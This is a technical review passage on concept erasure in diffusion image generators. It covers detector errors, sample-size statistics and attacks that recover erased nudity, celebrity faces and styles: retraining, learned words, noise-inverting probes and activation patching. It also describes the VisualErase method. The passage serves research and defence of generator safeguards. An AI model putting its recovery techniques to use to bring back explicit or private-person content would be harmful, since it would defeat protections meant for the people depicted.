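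The nudity detector NudeNet can flag images that contain no recognisable nudity. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new eraser and checked NudeNet's results on the eraser's output. NudeNet had flagged censor-like blurs, male torsos, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets. In one set of 118 cases, it flagged 36, while a stricter evaluator found recognisable nudity in none. An eraser that blurs bodies can therefore seem less effective than it is.

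The stricter evaluator combines NudeNet's score with two answers from LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about pictures. In a set of 83 labelled pictures, it flagged 15 of the 19 explicit ones and none of the other 64. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same pictures, so it probably does somewhat worse on new ones. They also built it to judge a competition that included their own eraser, although its input did not identify which model had made each picture.

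The two detectors give different results even for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the same ordinary prompts, NudeNet flagged 94% of the pictures and the stricter evaluator flagged 36%. Correcting for the explicit pictures that the evaluator misses would raise its figure only to about 45%. The rest of the gap must come from NudeNet's false alarms and from the evaluator's narrower definition, which excludes underwear and bare male chests.

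Other detectors have similar problems. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector identified eight faces from the new eraser as Taylor Swift, though Xiang and colleagues report that none looks like her. A standard image classifier labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench, one of the most common test concepts in this field.

Small tests add another source of error. The style comparison in *VisualErase* used 50 prompts that should produce a Van Gogh. Two erasers, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, produced none that the classifier recognised. (STEREO alternates between searching for inputs that bring the concept back and erasing again.) If the true rate is $p$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing none in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

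$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

If none of 50 trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The upper limit after $n$ trials with no successes is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 300 pictures with no successes to show that the rate is below 1%.

A test with 50 pictures would be too few to show that an eraser had completely removed watermarks. An eraser that only halved the original rate of 11% would still produce no watermarks in 50 pictures about 6% of the time.

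### Comparison with a model trained on clean data

A detector with false alarms would flag some images even after perfect erasure, so the detection rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a model trained without the feature. With its altered captions, Geom-Erasing came within 0.1 percentage points of such a model's rate on watermarks.

This comparison is demanding, but it covers only what the models draw for the test prompts. Geom-Erasing's model and the clean model have nearly the same watermark rate on plain prompts, but only Geom-Erasing's model was trained to draw a watermark where a caption specifies one.

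The comparison also requires a second training run on data known to be clean. That is practical for fine-tuning on a few hundred drawings or even 160,000 photographs, but few research groups could afford to repeat Stable Diffusion's original training.

The clean model would also be the natural control for all the tests that follow, because anything a stronger test finds in it cannot be left over from the erased concept. Researchers have mostly neglected this use.

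### Recovery after brief retraining

If an eraser only suppresses a concept, a little more training might bring it back. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this with ESD and with UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights directly. They erased ten kinds of object and five painters' styles, then retrained each model either on pictures of the concept or by reversing ESD's training to move the model towards the concept.

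The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten objects:

| Eraser | Original model | After erasure | Retrained by reversing ESD | Retrained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

(The paper's text gives 59.03%, but its table gives 48.80%, which matches the average of the figures for the individual objects.) In a timing test on one object, the retraining took less than seven minutes on a consumer graphics card.

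Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased models had kept most of what they knew, but the results could also mean that the models learned the objects again. The example-based method, DreamBooth, is designed to teach a model things it has never seen, such as one person's dog. After retraining on examples, the model that had lost chain saws drew recognisable ones 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.25% for the original model, so at least some of that must be new learning.

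The reversed training has a different problem, because its published formula computes the target predictions with the original model's weights. If the code matches the formula, the erased model only had to learn to reproduce the original model's predictions.

To tell whether retraining recovers an erased concept or teaches it anew, one would retrain, in exactly the same way, a clean model that was never trained on the concept. Let $R_e(n)$ be the erased model's recognition rate after $n$ updates and $R_c(n)$ the clean model's. Only the difference $R_e(n) - R_c(n)$ is evidence that part of the concept survived erasure. Liu and Zhang measured $R_e$ but had no clean model for measuring $R_c$.

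Their results for styles are harder to interpret. They used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched a text such as "a Van Gogh-style painting". For Caravaggio, the original model scored 0.226, and the ESD model retrained on examples scored 0.971. CLIP scores between a picture and a text are almost never close to 1, so the 0.971 may come from comparing pictures with pictures. Either way, a score four times the original model's cannot measure how much of the original model's knowledge returned.

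The golf ball results show how noisy the test can be. UCE barely erased the golf ball, leaving it recognisable in 68.5% of pictures, and retraining on examples then reduced that to 15%.

### Learned words, unfinished pictures and extra noise

Other tests leave the erased model's weights alone and look for inputs that bring the concept back. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared seven erasers on ten objects and three painting styles. Besides ordinary prompts, they tried a learned word from textual inversion, a picture that the original model had begun and the erased model finished, and extra noise during sampling. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, with unrelated concepts in the last column:

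| Eraser | Ordinary prompts | Learned word | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention weights | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other weights | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
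| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

RECE repeats UCE-style edits until little of the concept's encoding remains. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights opposite to the change from that training.

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. The other tests divide them into two groups, which Lu and colleagues explain with two mechanisms. In avoidance, the eraser changes how a prompt guides the image, steering the model away from the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction, the eraser makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. The three methods that best resist these tests also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

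Avoidance alone can do little about an implicit concept, since there is no request to redirect.

Several of these tests also give the erased model part of the concept they are testing for. The unfinished pictures come from the original model, which has already sketched the concept's layout. When the original model did twice as many of the steps before handing over, STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. That could mean STEREO left some knowledge of the concept in the model, or just that more of the concept was already in the picture.

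In an inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered part of a picture of the concept and had each erased model fill the gap. A classifier then recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that was never covered. The model erased with gradient ascent filled in almost nothing meaningful and still scored 62%, so most of the score seems to come from the visible part.

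The test with extra noise gives each model several chances and keeps the picture that best matches the concept. Lu and colleagues tried seven noise levels. If that means seven independent tries per case, UCE's ordinary rate of 4.4% would rise to

$$1 - (1-0.044)^7 \approx 27\%$$

without any help from the noise. The measured 21.9% is lower than that. For the version of ESD that changes the other weights, seven tries would raise 1.0% only to about 7%, so the measured 27.7% does suggest that noise helps the concept return.

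A learned word can also fail to recover a concept for reasons unrelated to erasure. In *VisualErase*, Xiang and colleagues tested for nudity with Concept Inversion, the learned-word attack that Park and colleagues had tried on DUO. It succeeded in 3.5% of cases on the unmodified model and 46.5% on the model after ESD. The unmodified model can draw nudity, since it did so for 36% of ordinary prompts, so the search for a learned word must have worked badly on it. If each model got only one learned word, a single poor search would lower that model's score in every case. A low score from this kind of test is therefore weak evidence of removal unless the same test succeeds on the original model.

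### Probes that use no text

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for erased concepts without using text. Its probe takes a picture of the concept and searches for starting noise from which the erased model, given an empty prompt, generates that picture. A positive result means that such noise exists and that a classifier recognises the concept in the image generated from it. The target pictures came from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

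The *VisualErase* paper uses the same probe and adds figures for the unmodified model. In this table, Van Gogh scores come from the style classifier and nudity scores from the stricter evaluator:

| Model | Van Gogh, ordinary prompts | Van Gogh, text-free probe | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, text-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76% | 76% | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 2% | 60% | 2.5% | 39.0% |
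| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 70% | 33.9% | 44.9% |
| AC | 12% | 72% | – | – |
| SPM | 42% | 74% | – | – |
| UCE | – | – | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| MACE | 4% | 72% | 0.0% | 43.2% |
| RECE | 18% | 72% | 0.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 68% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | – | – | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 0% | 46% | 0.0% | 47.5% |

AC retrains the model to treat the concept's name as a more neutral one, and MACE combines edits to the attention layers with small added weights.

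The unmodified model scored 76% on Van Gogh both with ordinary prompts and with the probe. If the probe's targets were the pictures made with ordinary prompts, the classifier probably fails to recognise the other 24% even when the probe reproduces them well. That would make 76% about the highest possible score, and most of the erased models came close to it. With 50 cases, differences of a few points are not meaningful, and only STEREO scored clearly below the unmodified model.

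On nudity, the erased models scored about the same as the unmodified one, and with 118 cases, the small differences could be due to chance. A case counted as positive if either the ordinary picture or the probe's picture was explicit. The ordinary picture was explicit in 42 of the unmodified model's 50 positive cases, while for most of the erased models, nearly all the positive cases came from the probe.

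The general result holds under both detectors, but these numbers and the ranking of erasers depend heavily on which one is used. By NudeNet's count, the probe succeeded on 74% to 100% of nudity cases after erasure. SalUn had the lowest rate by that count, but it tied with STEREO for the highest by the stricter evaluator's count.

The text-free probe differs most from text-based searches on faces. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, five prompt searches recovered none of them, while the probe recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases, respectively. For objects, the probe's average over eight erasers ranged from 75% for tench to 89.5% for churches, although the tench figure is less reliable because the classifier has trouble with tench. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a generator with a different architecture. Ordinary prompts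 then produced no parachutes, but the probe recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasers cut the link between text and picture but leave the visual knowledge in place.

### Is the probe only reconstructing its target?

The main objection is that the probe starts from a picture of the concept. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's latent, which is enough to store the whole picture. The erased model might then only be reconstructing the picture that the probe stored in the noise.

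An extreme case shows how this can happen. The sampler that the probe relies on adds no randomness, and each of its steps is

$$z_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t} + \sigma_{t-1}\,\hat\epsilon$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction. Take a useless network that always predicts $\hat\epsilon = 0$. Each step then only multiplies the latent by $\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t$. If the "noise" at the start is $\alpha_T z$, a faint copy of the target picture $z$, the steps scale it back up and end at exactly $z$. The reconstruction is perfect, and the network knows nothing.

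Xiang and colleagues found that this danger is real by running an earlier version of their probe on an untrained network with random weights. The network still produced recognisable results for 60% of the Van Gogh targets and 88% of the Taylor Swift targets. Its Van Gogh rate was as high as that of ESD's model with the new probe.

TINA+ adds a constraint to prevent this. Real noise has a predictable energy, meaning the sum of its squared values. With $D = 16{,}384$ numbers in the latent, a picture mixed with noise up to step $t$ should on average have the energy

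$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \alpha_t^2\,\|z\|^2 + \sigma_t^2\,D$$

At the noisy end, the expected energy is close to 16,384. The faint copy in the example has far lower energy, $\alpha_T^2\|z\|^2$. TINA+ penalises latents whose energy is much too low. With this penalty, the random network produced no recognisable Van Gogh or Taylor Swift in 50 attempts at each. On unmodified Stable Diffusion, the energy already followed the expected course, so the penalty had little effect.

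This answers the crudest form of the objection, since a positive result from TINA+ does depend on the network having been trained. But the constraint checks only the noise's energy, and noise can have the right energy and still contain a picture. A starting point whose energy is 91% random noise and 9% picture pattern would pass. The constraint also doesn't check that neighbouring positions are unrelated, as they are in real noise.

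The larger problem is the control. An untrained network cannot draw anything, so it differs from an erased model in far more than the missing concept. A better control would be a trained network that had never seen the concept, but Xiang and colleagues did not test one. Such a network would probably often reconstruct the concept anyway, because people use the same kind of inversion to edit their own photographs, which show faces and rooms the model has never seen. An erased model's ability to reconstruct Taylor Swift's face may therefore only mean that it can draw faces.

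Xiang and colleagues also examined the activity inside the erased models. The starting noises for churches, parachutes, tench and garbage trucks looked alike, but the activity they caused fell into four separate groups. They consider this consistent with leftover knowledge of each concept, but it is equally consistent with reconstruction, because a network drawing a church will have different activity from one drawing a fish.

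Some evidence supports their reading. STEREO's lower score for Van Gogh suggests that the result depends on the erasure method. The probe also failed almost completely on the *VisualErase* model, so not every trained network can be made to reconstruct the target.

Even a sound positive result would show only that suitable starting noise exists, not how often ordinary sampling would begin from it. A watermark that appears in one picture in nine is a practical problem. If a picture appears only from noise found by a search, it may never turn up in normal use, though someone determined to get it could run the search.

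### Putting activations back

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal activity. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The test identifies features that respond to the concept in the original model and are weaker in the erased one. It then adds the original model's response back while the erased model generates an image, and a detector checks whether the concept returns.

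Shi and colleagues applied six erasers to 13 concepts and could test 67 of the 78 eraser-concept combinations. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than with a matched random change to the activations, and the difference was statistically significant. Concepts recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations, including 26 of the 28 that involved objects or nudity but only 14 of the 39 that involved painters' styles or copyrighted content. The total is somewhat generous because it includes any combination that recovered under either of two ways of choosing where to intervene. One way recovered 37 and the other 22.

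At the better sites, the concept returned in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 2% for random changes and 4% for directions taken from a different concept. The effect therefore depends on adding the right information. This is also the test's main weakness, because the information comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the erased model may be building the concept from what the test supplies, and that it is unknown how much knowledge is left after erasure.

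They also call the main results exploratory, because they had seen some test results before settling the method. When they fixed everything in advance and repeated the test for cats erased with UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the main experiment, and in none of the 48 random controls. Three people who judged a sample found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures and 1 of 20 controls. A trial on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, a difference that could easily be chance.

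Here too, detectors sometimes gave high scores to pictures that showed only parts of an object. Some had cat fur but no cat, and in others repeated bicycle frames replaced the person in the prompt.

Which weights an eraser changes seems to affect whether erased concepts can be recovered. Five of the six erasers changed only the cross-attention weights, and 35 of their 54 tested concepts recovered. With the version of ESD that changes the other weights, 5 of 13 recovered. Lu and colleagues' learned words were also much less successful against that version.

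### Tests on watermarks and QR codes

For watermarks and QR codes, the evidence of removal is mostly how often a detector still finds them in generated images. Geom-Erasing was tested this way on watermarks, QR codes and stray text, but only the watermark test also compared it with a model trained on clean data. None of the retraining tests, text-free probes or other searches described here included a watermark or a QR code.

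The closest case is the ASICS logo in Shi and colleagues' experiments, also a small graphic mark. They could test five erasers on it, and by their criterion the logo returned after one of them, UCE, at a rate of 27%. The rate for the other four was 9% or less. But the prompts named the logo, so it was not an implicit concept.

This gap is less serious for watermarks than for nudity. Few people would bother to restore a stock agency's watermark, so the rate on ordinary prompts matters most, provided that the sample is large and a second detector or a person checks it. The gap is more serious for an erased private face than for a watermark, because someone may well want to restore the face.

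Planted features could also provide the control that the stronger tests lack. Researchers could fine-tune one model on drawings with QR codes and then erase the codes from it, and fine-tune another on the same drawings without codes. They could then retrain both models on a few drawings with codes, or run a text-free probe on both with the same targets. If the erased model relearned the codes no faster than the other model, and the probe succeeded equally often on both, there would be no sign that the erased model had retained the codes. Stable Diffusion's original training data almost certainly included QR codes, so a symbol invented for the experiment would make a cleaner test.

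## Redirecting generation that uses no prompt, 2026

The text-free probe recovered erased concepts from most models but failed almost completely on VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2026. Like DUO, VisualErase trains the denoiser on pairs of pictures. It also trains the unconditional prediction, which most erasers do not train directly. An implicit concept appears even though nobody requests it, so changing what the model draws without a prompt might remove it.

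### Making the counterpart images

Each pair has a source image that shows the target and a counterpart from which an editing program has removed the target. Xiang and colleagues make the counterparts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their own machines, using a procedure that depends on the target.

Van Gogh's style covers the whole picture, so the editor repaints everything as a realistic scene. Two other programs map the source image's soft outlines and the distance of each part of the scene from the viewer. An add-on called ControlNet makes the editor follow both maps, which preserves the layout. The researchers made ten counterparts for each of 100 source images, giving 1,000 pairs.

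For Taylor Swift, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector finds the face and the editor replaces it with an invented woman's face in the same pose and lighting. The researchers generated six candidates for each of 50 source images, using different edit strengths and random seeds. The detector did not list Swift among its 20 most likely names for any of the 300 candidates. The researchers kept one candidate per source, based on how natural the face looked and how well it fitted the scene.

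For nudity, NudeNet locates the exposed areas and an inpainting model covers them with opaque clothing that suits the scene. This gave 109 pairs.

The face and clothing edits are local, so the program restores the original pixels everywhere else:

$$x^{\text{ref}} = \Omega \odot \tilde x + (1-\Omega)\odot x^{\text{src}}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the edited picture, and the mask $\Omega$ is 1 inside the edited area, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the edge. DUO's editing technique redraws the whole picture and cannot guarantee this kind of match.

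Xiang and colleagues also tried a commercial GPT-based image service. It refused to replace Swift's face, even when they described the task as removing her identity. When they gave it only written descriptions of the scenes, it produced good photographs, but with different poses, objects and camera angles. A model trained on such pairs would learn to change those too.

### From a pair of pictures to a training target

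Training adds noise to the source latent, giving $z_t^{\text{src}} = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t\epsilon$. If the denoiser predicts $\hat\epsilon$, its estimate of the clean latent is $(z_t^{\text{src}} - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. Xiang and colleagues want this estimate to equal the counterpart $z^{\text{ref}}$ instead of the source. Solving for the prediction gives the target:

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t^{\text{src}} - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}})$$

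Substituting the definition of $z_t^{\text{src}}$ gives the second form, which is the true noise plus a correction that is zero wherever the source and counterpart agree. SafeGen's target has the same form but uses a mosaic instead of the realistic counterpart.

As the noise falls, $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ rises and the correction grows. For an example with realistic values, take Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, which *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) sets out. It has 1,000 levels, from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.9 in the source and 0.3 in the counterpart, and the random noise added there is 0.5:

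| | Level 800, mostly noise | Level 200, mostly picture |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_t$ | 0.193 | 0.869 |
| $\sigma_t$ | 0.981 | 0.495 |
| Noisy value | 0.664 | 1.030 |
| Target | 0.618 | 1.553 |
| Correction | 0.118 | 1.053 |

At level 200, a denoiser that predicts 1.553 gives a clean estimate of $(1.030 - 0.495 \times 1.553)/0.869 \approx 0.30$, which is the counterpart's value. If the number were 0.9 in both pictures, the target would be 0.5 at both levels, as in ordinary training.

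The correction is about nine times as large at noise level 200 as at level 800. Because the loss squares the error, a denoiser that starts by predicting the true noise has about 80 times as much loss at level 200. The published loss has no weights to offset this, so training probably concentrates on pictures that are nearly finished. The 2024 version of Forget-Me-Not instead measured the distance between clean estimates, which would give every noise level the same starting loss.

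### Training with the prompt and without it

At each update, the denoiser processes the same noisy source twice, once with the source's prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt. Both predictions have the same target:

$$L_{\text{cond}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{src}},t,c) - \epsilon^{\text{redir}}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{uncond}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{src}},t,\varnothing) - \epsilon^{\text{redir}}\|^2$$

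The guidance formula shows why an implicit concept must be removed from both predictions. As with SafeGen, removing a watermark only from the unconditional prediction would backfire, making it $1+w$ times as strong in the output. If it were removed only from the prediction with the prompt, guidance would still subtract it $w$ times over, which could damage the part of the image where the watermark would have been. These are extreme cases, because the two predictions share their weights.

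*ACE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also trains the unconditional prediction, but in the opposite direction, to stop people from editing pictures of an erased character. An eraser that responds only to the word "Pikachu" won't prevent someone from giving the model a picture of Pikachu and asking it to add sunglasses. ACE moves the unconditional prediction towards the character. Guidance subtracts that prediction, so it steers the picture away from the character whatever the prompt.

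Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the character more likely to appear in pictures generated from the unconditional prediction alone, and they add a further correction to limit the risk. The text-free probe generates pictures this way, so ACE might do badly on it. ACE also needs a word for the target. VisualErase moves both predictions in the same direction, so its effect does not depend on the subtraction.

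To protect the rest of the model, Xiang and colleagues reuse the counterparts as a retain set. They add noise to each counterpart, giving $u_t$, and train the new model to match a frozen copy of the original, $\epsilon_{\text{orig}}$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|\epsilon_{\text{orig}}(u_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(u_t,t,y)\|^2$$

The prompt $y$ is either the source's prompt or the empty one, with equal probability. The full loss is $0.5\,L_{\text{cond}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{uncond}} + L_{\text{retain}}$.

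The retention loss can conflict with the erasure. If the source's prompt specifies a Van Gogh, the frozen model steers a very noisy counterpart towards a Van Gogh, and the retention loss trains the new model to do the same. At that noise level, source and counterpart look much alike, so the denoiser gets two different targets for similar inputs. The results suggest that this does little harm, perhaps because the correction is small at high noise. The conflict should also be milder for a watermarked sofa, whose prompt does not mention a watermark.

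### Van Gogh, Taylor Swift and nudity

Xiang and colleagues tested each erased model with ordinary prompts, six attacks that search for prompts or learned words, and the text-free probe. The table compares unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the model after VisualErase. The nudity figures come from the researchers' stricter evaluator:

| Target | Ordinary prompts | Most successful text attack | Text-free probe | FID |
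|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 76% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 14.0 → 14.7 |
| Taylor Swift | 100% → 0% | 100% → 8% | 100% → 6% | 14.0 → 13.8 |
| Nudity | 35.6% → 0% | 70.5% → 0.1% | 42.4% → 0% | 14.0 → 15.5 |

CLIP scores on everyday captions stayed within 0.1 points of the original 26.6. STEREO, the strongest earlier eraser on Van Gogh, had a higher FID than VisualErase for all three targets. Training VisualErase on Van Gogh took 14.2 minutes on one H100 graphics card, compared with 30.0 for STEREO. Neither figure includes the time spent preparing the pictures.

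Xiang and colleagues attribute the 8% for Taylor Swift to the celebrity detector's mistakes, but do not offer that explanation for the 6% from the probe (three of 50 pictures).

The nudity result depends much more on the evaluator. By NudeNet's count, the text-free probe still succeeded in 19.5% of cases after VisualErase, and the most successful text attack in 30.5%. SalUn and STEREO resisted text attacks better, with highest success rates of 15.5% and 25.4%, though VisualErase remained far ahead of both on the probe. NudeNet certainly makes mistakes on these pictures, but VisualErase roughly matches SalUn and STEREO against text attacks on nudity only under the evaluator that its own designers built.

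Some of the model's pictures show clothes over areas that would have been bare, and others show a blur or censor-like texture there. The evaluator counts both as successful erasure. The counterparts showed natural clothing, so the blur is a side effect of the training.

One possible cause is that the clothes vary from pair to pair. When the input doesn't determine the garment, a squared-error loss favours an average of the possible garments, which looks blurred. Ordinary generators have the same problem but sharpen the picture in later steps. Here, later steps may not do so, because the losses train the model only on noisy sources and noisy counterparts, and a partly redirected picture is neither.

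### What the unconditional training contributes

To separate the effects of the three losses, Xiang and colleagues trained four versions on Van Gogh:

| Training | Recovered by the text-free probe | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the source's prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus the retention loss | 0% | 14.7 |

Training with an empty prompt accounts for nearly all of the resistance to the probe. The difference between 2% and 0% is one picture out of 50, so this test cannot show that combining the two is better than training with an empty prompt alone. The retention loss lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, and the style did not return.

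The fall from 66% to 2% is large, but the probe runs the model with an empty prompt, the same condition under which $L_{\text{uncond}}$ trains it. Five of VisualErase's six designers, including the first author, also designed the probe, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Xiang and colleagues did not check whether brief retraining brings the concepts back.

For an implicit concept, it matters more whether training with an empty prompt carries over to prompts not used in training. The comparison does not show this, because Xiang and colleagues do not report how often each version produced a Van Gogh from ordinary prompts. Transfer in the other direction was weak, since training on the same pairs with their prompts changed the model's unconditional prediction so little that the probe still recovered 66% of the pictures. A denoiser can evidently learn to apply a correction mainly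 under the kind of prompt it was trained with. SafeGen's results are more encouraging, because it trained only with an empty prompt and still removed nudity from pictures made with thousands of prompts.

### Which layers to train

SafeGen trained only the self-attention layers. Xiang and colleagues compared that choice with others, again on Van Gogh and with all three losses. The text attack in this table, UnlearnDiffAtk, was the most successful one on the unmodified model:

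| Weights trained | Text attack | Text-free probe | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| All self-attention | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Both kinds of attention | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional weights | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

Changing only the keys and values worked worst, probably because with an empty prompt they are the same for every picture, so changing them gives the model little scope to respond to what a particular picture shows. The queries vary with the picture, and once the training included them, the probe's success rate fell from 46% to 2%.

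Xiang and colleagues chose to train both kinds of attention because this blocked every attack in the table. Training self-attention alone gave the best FID, but three of 50 text attacks succeeded, a difference from zero that could easily be chance. Self-attention alone may be the better choice for an implicit concept, because its changes should depend less on the prompt.

When Xiang and colleagues trained both kinds of attention to erase nudity, the probe still succeeded in 6.8% of cases. They therefore ranked the weights outside cross-attention by gradient size and trained the top 10% for 5,000 updates, compared with 1,000 for the other targets. That reduced the rate to 0%. They compared these settings using the same probe results that they report as the final score, so the score may slightly overstate how well the method works.

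### What erasing a watermark would take

VisualErase's losses don't require a name for the target. The prompt $c$ could be "a grey sofa by a window", with a watermarked sofa as the source and the same sofa without the mark as the counterpart. Training with the prompt would cover the situation where watermarks actually appear, and training without it might help with other prompts. In the earlier example, the watermark covered 7% of the picture, or about 288 of the latent's 4,096 positions. The correction would be close to zero everywhere else, so the sofa should remain intact.

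Xiang and colleagues did not try to erase a concept that has no prompt name. The concepts they tested were Van Gogh, Taylor Swift, nudity and tench, which all have names that the model responds to. For tench, they show only a few sample pictures. None of their experiments included a watermark or a QR code.

Making the pairs would be the difficult part. A detector would have to find each watermark, and the inpainting model that covers it might draw a new one, so someone would have to screen the results. For a feature without a detector, such as a private person's face, people could mark the pictures by hand, which would be practical for a set as small as the 50 pairs used for Taylor Swift.

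Image pairs would be much easier to make for QR codes. Liu and colleagues pasted the codes onto Pokémon drawings, so each original drawing is already an exact counterpart to the version with a code. A quarter of the roughly 640 drawings would give about 160 pairs, more than VisualErase needed for nudity.

### Newer generators

VisualErase has also been tried only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that the field has since moved towards transformers trained with flow matching, such as Flux, which predict a velocity instead of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an eraser for Flux that applies ESD's loss to velocities, so *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) is too strict in saying that this shift makes ESD incompatible with Flux.

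VisualErase's target also converts easily. A typical flow-matching model mixes picture and noise as $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$ and learns the velocity $v = \epsilon - z$. Its clean estimate is $z_t - t\hat v$, and setting this equal to the counterpart gives

$$v^{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}}}{t} = (\epsilon - z^{\text{src}}) + \frac{z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}}}{t}$$

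This is again the ordinary target plus a correction that is zero where the pictures agree and grows as the noise falls. Even with the same form, the results may not be as good, and the choice of layers would have to be tested again on the new architecture. In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), NudeNet found 275 exposed body parts in Flux's pictures after ESD and 245 after UCE, compared with 197 and 83 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

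Other erasers have been tested more widely. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Flux, and report attack success rates 4.92 times lower than the strongest competitor's. Their method searches the neighbourhood of a concept's embedding for weak points, so their results don't test VisualErase's approach. No independent group appears to have replicated VisualErase. Xiang and colleagues promise to release the program that makes the pairs once a conference or journal accepts the paper, and the pairs themselves where licences and safety allow.
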